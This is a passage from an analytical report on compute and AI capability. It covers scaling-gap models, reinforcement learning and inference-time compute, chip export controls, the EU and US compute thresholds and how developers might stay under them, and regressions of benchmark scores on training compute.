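Suppose that the mapping does hold. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that developers with little compute will still approach the leaders, because extra compute reduces loss by less and less. They compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on training, with a leader whose spending starts at the same level and grows by a factor g_i each year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware, which improves by a factor g_h a year, and from better algorithms, which improve by g_a. After t years, the difference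 in loss is

ΔL = A·[(g_h·g_a)^t·C₀]^(−α) − A·[(g_h·g_a·g_i)^t·C₀]^(−α)

C₀ is the starting compute of about 10²⁰ operations, A is 1070, and α is here the exponent for compute, 0.155. With their values of 1.4 for hardware, 2.8 for algorithms and 3.57 for spending, the gap rises and then falls:

| Years | Leader's compute relative to the meek developer's | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
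| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 (peak) |
| 5 | 580 times | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 |

The time of the peak is

t = ln[ln(g_h·g_a·g_i) / ln(g_h·g_a)] / (α·ln g_i)

The peak comes later if loss falls more slowly with compute. With an exponent of 0.1, close to Porian and colleagues' estimate, it would come after about five years.

If a restriction holds one developer at a tenth of its rival's compute, that developer's reducible loss is always 43 per cent higher than its rival's. But both losses fall as compute grows, so the difference between them roughly halves each time both developers' compute grows a hundredfold. As with scarce text, a shrinking difference need not mean that the restriction is failing.

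Convergence depends heavily on shared progress. The factor of 2.8 for algorithms comes from an uncertain estimate by Ho and colleagues, and in the model the meek developer gets all of it. If the leaders keep their best methods secret, or if many gains need large training runs, the meek developer catches up more slowly.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were rapidly closing the gap to the best models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But a model that is cheap to run may have been expensive to train, or may have learned from another model that was. When they used parameter counts as a rough guide to training compute, the gap looked constant or growing, and they call these data inconclusive. Their curve from loss to MMLU scores also ignores differences in training text, because they calculated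 each model's loss from its size and token count instead of measuring it.

### When a small difference in loss still matters

A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues qualified the argument. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that whether the gap closes depends on how one measures capability. If a measure has an upper limit, as a test score does, the gap must eventually vanish, because both developers approach the same limit. If it has no limit, the gap vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow. (The proof assumes that the measure grows fairly regularly.)

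The same ability can have measures of both kinds. Suppose a model needs T tokens to answer a question, and each token is correct independently of the others. If L is reducible loss, the chance of a correct answer is about e^(−LT), so for small errors the error rate is about LT. Halving the error rate then requires halving L, which takes roughly 90 times the compute. Accuracy approaches 100 per cent, but the logarithm of 1/error, which counts the "nines" in a figure such as 99.9 per cent, keeps rising in proportion to log C. The index K in the earlier worked example behaves the same way, so a tenfold lead is always worth 10 points.

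Long tasks make the difference concrete. If each step fails with probability ε, a model has an even chance of finishing about 0.69/ε steps without a mistake. Let a restricted developer have a tenth of its rival's compute, and therefore 1.43 times its error rate:

| | Rival | Restricted developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on one step, now | 99.0% | 98.57% | 0.43 points |
| Steps completed half the time, now | 69 | 48 | 21 |
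| Success on one step, later | 99.90% | 99.857% | 0.043 points |
| Steps completed half the time, later | 693 | 484 | 209 |

Between the two dates, the gap between the same models shrinks to a tenth on a single step but grows tenfold in task length. Someone who checks a program after every step will soon hardly notice which model wrote it, while someone who wants to hand over a month's work will notice the difference more and more. The later date may not be far off, because cutting the error rate to a tenth takes about 2.8 million times the effective compute, which the leader in *Meek Models* would gain in under six years.

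Fogelson and colleagues conclude that what compute controls can achieve depends on the policy aim. If the restricted developer's hardware and algorithms keep improving, controls can only delay an ability that becomes harmful once a model passes a fixed level, such as guiding a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Controls can preserve a lasting gap when the advantage lies in doing ever longer or harder tasks. When only the best model wins, even a tiny lead may be enough to win.

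The mathematics is sound, but the link from loss to errors is idealised. It treats every part of the reducible loss as equally relevant to the task, which the results on training data contradict. It also assumes that steps fail independently and that one mistake ruins the task. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes can finish much longer tasks at the same error rate, and developers can teach that skill after pretraining without lowering the pretraining loss.

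## How do post-training and inference compute change the link?

Developers also spend compute on reinforcement learning after pretraining, and on longer or repeated attempts when the model runs. The pretraining compute estimate C ≈ 6ND includes neither, so two models with the same pretraining compute can differ widely in what they can do.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning for reasoning starts with problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a coding task with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common method then compares each reward with the average for that problem:

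advantage = reward − average reward

If 4 of 16 attempts at a problem are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The algorithm makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds some of the time.

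Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 chip-hours measuring how performance grows with this kind of training. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of successful attempts at unseen problems, R₀ is its starting value, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. In the largest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the results over the next 50,000.

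With B at 2, about the value for their best recipe, the cost of a tenfold cut depends almost entirely on where the developer started:

| Compute before the cut | Share of the possible gain before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × C_mid | 99.99% | 99% |
| 10 × C_mid | 99% | 50% |
| C_mid | 50% | 1% |

The last row is rough, because Khatri's team left the earliest part of each run out of the fit.

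The ceiling depends on the model and the training recipe. In one set-up, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A restriction that forces a developer to pretrain smaller models would therefore also lower what later training can achieve.

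These curves are more likely than pretraining exponents to shift when developers change their methods. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that such curves predicted later training better for some mixes of training problems and kinds of task than for others. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the best number of attempts per problem levels off at a point that depends on the model, the dataset and problem difficulty. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, accurately predicted the performance of game-playing agents with up to a hundred times more compute. But in one of their two games, the best model size did not always grow with compute, and they argue that scaling laws need not exist for every environment.

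### Spending compute at run time

A trained model uses about 2N operations per token, where N is its number of parameters, so a developer can use more compute on a question by letting the model write more. A reasoning model works through a problem at length in text before it answers, and may correct its mistakes as it does so.

Another method is to sample many answers and select one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 10 per cent, ten attempts raise the chance to 65 per cent and 44 attempts raise it to 99 per cent. To benefit, the developer needs a way to recognise the right answer. Tests can do this for code, and a majority vote often works for sums, but neither works for an essay.

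*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared sampling with revision, in which a model repeatedly rewrites its answer. Easy mathematics problems benefited most from revision, and harder ones from a mixture of revision and new attempts. Choosing the mixture by difficulty matched the performance of sampling alone with as little as a quarter of the compute. Without a safeguard, however, the model turned about 38 per cent of its correct answers into wrong ones during revision.

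Agents, which use tools over many steps, can combine these methods by working in several parallel sessions. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures their progress in Elo points, the units used for chess ratings. The best of ten independent attempts has ten-to-one odds of beating one further attempt, which corresponds to a 400-point lead. Sampling independent attempts and keeping the best therefore gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. Several agents improved faster than this at first, but with enough tokens all of them improved more slowly. Beyond that point, starting another session is a better use of compute than extending the current one.

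Parallel sampling can also save time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, found that it could reach the same accuracy as longer reasoning up to 1.6 times as fast, though it used more tokens.

The gains from reinforcement learning and repeated sampling overlap. Suppose a model solves one problem 50 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time, and reinforcement learning changes these rates to 95 per cent and zero. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 25.5 to 47.5 per cent. But with 1,000 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

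Cheng's team often found that reinforcement learning in mathematics raised single-attempt scores but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training raised the single-attempt score from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and the 1,024-attempt score from 34 to 51 per cent. Forecasters therefore can't simply multiply a gain from reinforcement learning by a gain from sampling more attempts.

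### One model, many scores

Once a score depends on how much compute the model may use, a single number describes only one point on a curve. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested this at the UK's AI Security Institute with models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They let the models resubmit answers and gave them far more tokens than usual. The last column here converts their average gains to a common scale:

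| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
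| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The token budget on TerminalBench grew too little to show much effect on scores. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on a set of hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million.

The gains are averages over very different models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains also depend on the rules of the test. McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any submission was right, and in half the runs they told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

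With large token budgets, newer models usually scored higher than older ones and solved harder problems. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate progress between generations. It can also misstate the gap between a restricted developer and its rival if one of their models makes better use of extra tokens.

### The exchange rate with training compute

Anson Ho and Arden Berg's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, 2025) expresses the gain from reasoning as an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. Ho and Berg fitted a curve of test scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across three tests and several pairs of models,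 the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10, although the reasoning models had probably used less than 20 per cent more training compute than the models they were compared with.

Users could switch extended reasoning on and off in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which made it possible to roughly separate the effects of training and longer reasoning. The two contributed about equally to the gain, so each would be equivalent to roughly tripling pretraining compute. These figures come from few models and depend on guesses about which older model each reasoning model came from. Reasoning also helps more on tests with checkable answers, and about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

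Other estimates concern inference alone. According to *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), developers can use less compute in training if they use more at inference, and vice versa. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* draws on that paper and an earlier study of board games to suggest that increasing inference compute tenfold is often equivalent to increasing pretraining compute 3 to 10 times.

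Newer data give a similar rate. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, while those trained with ten times as much needed 111,300. The paper describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the ratio of the two figures is about 14. If both models follow the balanced rule, the larger has 3.2 times the parameters and uses 3.2 times the operations per token, so the smaller one needs only about 4.5 times as many inference operations.

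No single rate holds for all tasks. Ruiloba Portilla also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times the compute of the other. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token, while on a test of customer-service tasks the smaller one gained more. In every period he examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens. Extra inference can replace some training compute, but on hard tasks it most helps developers who already have a strong model.

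### How much compute goes to post-training

DeepSeek used about 100,000 chip-hours for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75 per cent of the pretraining compute. The share rose quickly elsewhere, and OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained in 2025, is more capable than the earlier GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI reports that it took less total training compute because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

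Such growth can't last long. Two more tenfold increases from R1-Zero's level would make reinforcement learning use almost four times as much compute as pretraining. In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that reasoning training could reach the limit of companies' total training compute within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, which is about fourfold a year. Few companies publish how they split compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning for newer models, so it is hard to check when they reached this point.

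Increasing reinforcement learning compute may also improve performance less than increasing inference compute by the same factor. In OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundred times more inference compute raised scores on the AIME mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning compute raised them from about 33 to 66 per cent. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns against relying on this comparison because the charts have few points and no numbers on their compute axes.

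### When the larger model becomes cheaper

A small model that makes many attempts saves compute in training but uses more for every question. Snell and colleagues compared a small model with one that had M times the parameters and the same amount of training text. For the same total compute, the small model can use

M + 3 × (D_pretrain / D_inference) × (M − 1)

times as much inference as it would for a single attempt. D_inference is the number of tokens the larger model would generate over its working life. With M at 14, the allowance shrinks as use grows:

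| D_inference / D_pretrain | Inference available to the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

With light use, the small model did better than the larger one on easy and medium mathematics problems. On the hardest problems, or with heavy use, pretraining the larger model was usually better. The comparison somewhat favored the small model, because it allowed the larger one only one attempt and didn't count the compute used to judge each question's difficulty.

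The number of uses at which the larger model becomes cheaper follows from the same costs. Suppose that a model with 20 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens, needs 12 attempts of 1,000 tokens to do as well as one attempt by a model three times as large, trained on three times as much text:

| | Small model, 12 attempts | Large model, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 4.8 × 10²² | 4.32 × 10²³ |
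| Each question | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Total for 10 million questions | 5.3 × 10²² | 4.3 × 10²³ |
| Total for 10 billion questions | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

The large model takes 3.84 × 10²³ more operations to train but 3.6 × 10¹⁴ fewer to answer each question, so it uses less compute in total after about 1.1 billion questions. A service with ten million users who each ask ten questions a day would reach that number in 11 days, but a research group with a few million hard problems never would.

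Developers who expect to sample a model repeatedly can also change how they pretrain it. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimizes model size, training tokens and number of samples together, and finds that the best model is much smaller than under the balanced rule and trained on many more tokens. The smaller model's advantage persisted after post-training, even though heavily overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

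### A cap on pretraining

If a law capped only the size of pretraining runs, developers would have a strong reason to move compute into reinforcement learning and inference. A method that raised capability as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would offset a tenfold cut. Capability would keep rising while pretraining compute stayed at the cap, and forecasts based on past pretraining data would increasingly underestimate it.

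Extra inference compute can make up for less training compute only to a point. At 14 times the inference tokens for each tenfold increase in training compute, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would need about 2,700 times the tokens to perform like one trained with 10²⁷, and its scores would probably level off long before that.

Inference can also feed back into training. A developer can have a model reason at length about many problems, keep the best answers, train the model to produce them directly, and repeat the process with the improved model. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences for policy depend heavily on whether companies use inference to serve customers or to train models in this way. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running a standard set of tests fell by a median factor of 73 per year, which makes such training data much cheaper,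 but he could not observe whether companies run the full loop. One proposed international agreement would cap post-training separately for reasons like these.

### A limit on chips

A limit on the total number of chips restricts pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. These uses also compete with experiments and customers for the same chips. Each H800 in DeepSeek's service reportedly generated 1,850 tokens per second. At that rate, 10,000 chips generate about 1.6 trillion tokens a day, enough for 1.6 billion answers of 1,000 tokens, 160 million answers if the model reasons for 10,000 tokens, or 1.6 million agent sessions of a million tokens each. A popular service continues to need chips after the training run has ended, for as long as people use it.

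In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND described how such a shortage could build on itself. A company that can serve fewer users earns less and collects less data, so it can afford fewer chips for its next model. If AI agents also help with research, a rival with ten times the chips in effect has ten times as many agents. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, concluded that inference scaling "makes the case for export controls even stronger".

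The kind of chip also matters, because memory bandwidth limits generation more than arithmetic speed does. This favours chips like the H20, and longer reasoning makes bandwidth more limiting. A chip can read the model's parameters once for many users, but it must read a separate record of each user's earlier tokens. If the record takes 0.3 megabytes per token, then after 30,000 tokens of reasoning the chip must read 9 gigabytes for every new token, and it does little arithmetic on that data. For this reason, Heim expects the US controls on high-bandwidth memory to affect deployment more than training.

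Reinforcement learning also consists largely of generating attempts, and Khatri's team generated them on different chips from the ones that updated the model. A Chinese developer could use H20s to generate attempts and save its faster chips for the updates. Controls that limit only arithmetic speed don't prevent this.

The opposing view is that inference scaling weakens chip controls, because it lets a developer get strong results from modest hardware. This argument is convincing for a military laboratory with a good model and a limited set of hard problems, but much less so for a company that wants to sell agents to millions of people. In the worked trade-off, the small model's 12 attempts at each of 10 million questions take 4.8 × 10²¹ operations. A hundred chips rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second would finish in under six days, even at 10 per cent utilisation. Independent attempts also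 need no fast links between servers, so a scattered stock of rented or smuggled chips would be enough.

It is also uncertain how scarce chips are in practice. In the same interview, the historian Chris Miller noted that AI chips reportedly cost less to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests that either supply was adequate or demand was weak. Those prices date from about the end of 2024, before agents became widespread. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that worldwide demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. By November, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

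A shortage of inference compute may not show up in test scores. A developer can let its model use millions of tokens on a benchmark, then offer customers a version that reasons briefly, costs more or has usage limits. Prices, waiting times and usage limits would then be better evidence of a chip restriction's effect than the published score.

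## What would a legal threshold on training compute change?

A developer that crosses a legal threshold on training compute takes on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents, but can still use as much compute as it can afford. The threshold changes training decisions only if avoiding these duties is worth more to a developer than the capability it gives up by staying below the threshold. It can also change what developers count and report, and therefore the data later used to relate capability to compute.

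### The lines in the law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Amendments in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but not these duties, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

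A provider can contest the presumption with test results or forecasts, but must meet the duties while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how to count. They are not binding on courts or providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a general rule, a provider counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities before release:

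| Counts towards the 10²⁵ line | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and any other training that changes the model's parameters | Training a teacher model for distillation |
| Generating synthetic text that is not public, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic text that anyone can access |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges or starts from | Experiments that only teach the researchers something |

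A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls this a high bar that most fine-tuning will not reach. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) objects that fine-tuning has quickly changed models' capabilities with far less than a third of the compute. The distilled versions of Qwen2.5 support the objection, since fine-tuning the largest took only about 0.02 per cent of the compute that its pretraining probably used.

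California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The law took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on large developers, which Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* describes as those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which also uses 10²⁶, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that in 2025 the New York bill also had a dollar threshold.

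In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which set a national threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training compute. Developers of models above the threshold had to notify the government and share safety test results. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls this the first working example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

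### When stopping below the line pays

A developer gives up little by trimming a run that would have ended just above the line, and a lot by trimming a much larger one. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put the cost of 10²⁵ operations at about $7 million, on optimistic assumptions and without staff or experiments. Suppose that a developer's revenue rises by the same amount each time its compute doubles, and that it has planned the run of C₀ operations that maximises its profit. At that size, a little more compute is worth exactly what it costs. If p is the price per operation and T is the threshold, stopping at T lowers profit by

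p·C₀ × [ln(C₀/T) − 1 + T/C₀]

The developer should stop at the line only if the duties would cost more than this. With 10 capability points for every tenfold increase in compute, as in the earlier worked example, the figures for the EU's line are:

| Planned run (operations) | Capability lost by stopping at 10²⁵ | Cost of duties above which stopping pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 points | $0.3 million |
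| 2 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 points | $2.7 million |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 7.0 points | $28 million |
| 10²⁶ | 10 points | $98 million |

The threshold should therefore affect mid-sized developers much more than the leaders. Leading companies may also face lower extra costs, because many already test their models voluntarily. The extra costs would be higher for a company that faced a long delay before it could sell a covered model in Europe.

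Stopping training early to stay under a legal threshold reduces the model's real capability, but it does not change how much each operation contributes. If the developer spends the money it saved on better methods, its training becomes more efficient.

### Ways to lower the count

Developers can also keep the recorded figure down while giving up less capability, for example by splitting the work between models. With 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a developer could train two specialised models, each just under the threshold. In the worked example, each would be about 3 points weaker than one large model, although sending every question to the better-suited model might recover some of the loss. Splitting usually reduces the capability a developer gets from its total compute, but the system looks efficient when judged by the figure recorded for each model.

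*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) asked how regulators would count such combinations. The Commission's guidelines now answer part of that question by adding together the compute of two models when their parameters are merged. But *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that the Act covers models rather than whole systems. Two models that work together only when they run would therefore probably count separately.

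A company can also avoid having to notify the Commission by building on another company's model. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and adds 2.9 × 10²⁴ of its own. The total is 1.19 × 10²⁵, but the addition is less than a third of the original, so the company would not normally become the provider. If the original developer did the same work, it would have to notify the Commission even though the model would be no more capable, because all the compute it uses on a model from the start of pretraining counts towards that model's total. But the one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could decide otherwise.

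Moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning doesn't lower the recorded figure, since both the EU and California count it. The count excludes inference for users and the training of a teacher model for distillation, which can take far more compute than training the student. Relying on either can produce a more capable model for the same recorded figure, but much of the apparent efficiency comes from uncounted compute.

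A developer might also be able to lower its recorded compute by publishing its synthetic training text. Suppose a model writes training text for another model of the same size, and the developer keeps one token in ten. Writing the text then takes about 3.3 times as much compute as training on it. On a literal reading of the guidelines, the compute used to write the text would not count if the developer published it, so a run recorded as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would instead be recorded as 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model would be the same, but the developer's rivals would have access to its training text.

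Finally, a developer can choose how to estimate the total. The European Commission accepts any method the provider believes is accurate within 30 per cent. The three ways of counting DeepSeek-V3's operations would put a run three times as large at about 9.9 × 10²⁴, 1.1 × 10²⁵ or 1.3 × 10²⁵, and only the first is below the threshold. Changing the method would alter the recorded relationship between compute and capability even if the developer trained its model in the same way.

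### Looking for models just below the line

If developers avoid the duties by stopping training early or counting their compute favourably, there should be unusually many models just below a threshold and unusually few just above it. Neither Heim and Koessler nor Hooker tests for this, and both wrote before the European duties applied. Notifications to the Commission are not enough to test it, because developers below the threshold don't have to send them.

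A proper test would need the training compute of all large models, with release dates from before and after the duties began. It would also need comparisons with compute levels that have no legal meaning, such as 3 × 10²⁴, and with developers that don't sell in Europe. If 50 models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across the tenfold range around the threshold, about five should fall just below it, between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. Ten or more would fall there by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.

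Outside estimates of training compute are often too rough to show whether models cluster just below the threshold, since a 30 per cent error can put a model on the wrong side of it. Parameter counts, token counts and chip-hours would help to distinguish developers that trained with less compute from those that only reported less. If reported totals clustered below the threshold but totals recalculated from these records did not, the threshold would have changed how developers reported compute rather than how much they used.

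Definitions can also leave gaps that developers could exploit. The 2023 US order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Hooker notes that a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total, and gives the example of Galactica, a general scientific model with some of the same abilities as models trained mainly on biological data. Galactica dates from 2022, before the order, so it illustrates the gap but was not an attempt to exploit it.

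### Is compute good enough as a filter?

Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, but defend it because a developer can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design. Before training, a regulator can't evaluate the model or know how many people will use it. They recommend using compute only as a first filter to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny, then basing most safety measures on evaluations. They also argue that compute is hard to game, because using less of it with the same methods makes a model weaker. This is a good argument if a developer stops training early, but it is weaker if the developer moves work to stages that the rules don't count.

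Hooker's main objection is that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number. She shows that on one public leaderboard the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years, and that many larger models did worse than the best small ones. This is strong evidence against judging models by size but weaker evidence against a compute threshold, because a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on enough text. Hooker also cites Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and notes that lawmakers never justified the choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

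Filtering models by compute requires a weaker link between compute and capability than forecasting capability does. A legal threshold can still work as a filter if the slope of capability against compute changes, provided that few models below the threshold match those above it. DeepSeek-V3 is a clear exception, because its pretraining used about a third of the compute set by the EU's threshold, yet it performed at least as well as Llama 3.1 405B, which used nearly four times the threshold.

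Which compute to count has become a larger issue since 2024. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute, and at most about 14 per cent in the large cases they knew of. The growth of reinforcement learning has since undermined that reason. In February 2025, Caputo argued that rules based on pretraining were becoming outdated just as companies turned to reasoning models, and that the Act's wording would have to be "stretched quite far" to cover them. In July 2025, the Commission adopted a broad count that included fine-tuning and private synthetic data. This addresses part of the criticism, but the count still doesn't rise when a model gains capability by reasoning for longer at run time.

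Defenders reply that regulators can update the threshold. Pistillo and colleagues want every threshold to come with a mechanism for updating it, and the Commission can already adjust the EU's. Deciding whether to raise or lower a threshold is harder, because that depends on its purpose. A threshold of 10²⁵ meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger should fall to about 4.6 × 10²³ after three years if methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated. If it is meant to catch only the most advanced models, and their training compute grows fourfold a year, it should rise to 6.4 × 10²⁶ over the same period.

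The EU has chosen the second aim for its systemic-risk category, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The California Legislature acknowledges the other concern in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which finds that models behind the frontier may also pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need further legislation.

Hooker would set the threshold at a percentile of training compute among the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentile threshold would keep up with the technology, but a developer planning a long training run couldn't be sure what the threshold would be when the run finished.

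Evaluations can show that a model above the compute threshold is harmless, but they won't reveal a dangerous model below it unless someone has a reason to test it. The Commission can designate such models, but this helps only if it learns about them in time, for example from its scientific panel, public test scores or user numbers.

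## What do regressions of capability on compute measure?

Most estimates of how much compute matters come from models that developers chose to train and release, because few outsiders can run large experiments. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and attributed 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute. Their regression describes how scores and compute varied together in those years, but it does not isolate the effect of extra compute for a developer whose methods stayed the same. The frontier result also depends on some doubtful compute figures.

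### The regression

The measure of capability is the score on MMLU-Pro, rescaled so that guessing earns zero. Mertens and colleagues convert each score y to log-odds, which are 0 at a score of 50 per cent and have no upper limit, and fit

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Training compute C is calculated as 6ND. The period effect captures improvements that all developers share. The developer effect is a company's lasting advantage or disadvantage at a given level of compute (its "secret sauce"), and the model effect is whatever remains. Ten major developers each have their own effect, measured against a group of small developers.

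The slope β is 0.79, with a standard error of 0.19. If this relationship were causal, a tenfold cut in compute would lower a score of 50 per cent to 31 per cent, and a score of 85 per cent to 72 per cent. Compute accounts for 32 per cent of the variation in performance across all the models, and model effects account for 47 per cent.

Mertens and colleagues convert a period or developer effect into compute by finding the multiple of compute, M, that would raise the log-odds by the same amount. This requires β·log₁₀ M to equal the effect, so M = 10^(effect/β). Microsoft's effect is 1.407 and β is 0.789, so M is 10^1.78, or about 60.

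| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|
| Models from the last period and the first | 0.69 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek and small developers | 0.28 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia and small developers | 1.41 | about 61 |
| Models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, same developer | 1.27 | 41 |

Small errors in the slope change the factors a lot because the slope is in the exponent. Holding Microsoft's effect at 1.407 and varying the slope across its 95 per cent confidence interval gives factors from 16 to about 2,600.

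The slope also differs between small and large models, so a single efficiency factor for a company means little without the scale at which it applies. Among major developers, the slope is 1.10 for models below the median compute and 0.47 for those above it. With these slopes, Microsoft's small models look 20 times as efficient as DeepSeek's, but its large ones look only 1.3 times as efficient. Nvidia has the largest advantage in the full sample, yet among large models every other major developer looks at least 20,000 times as efficient as Nvidia. That figure is not believable as a measure of skill and probably reflects a handful of unusual models.

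### How much of the frontier is compute?

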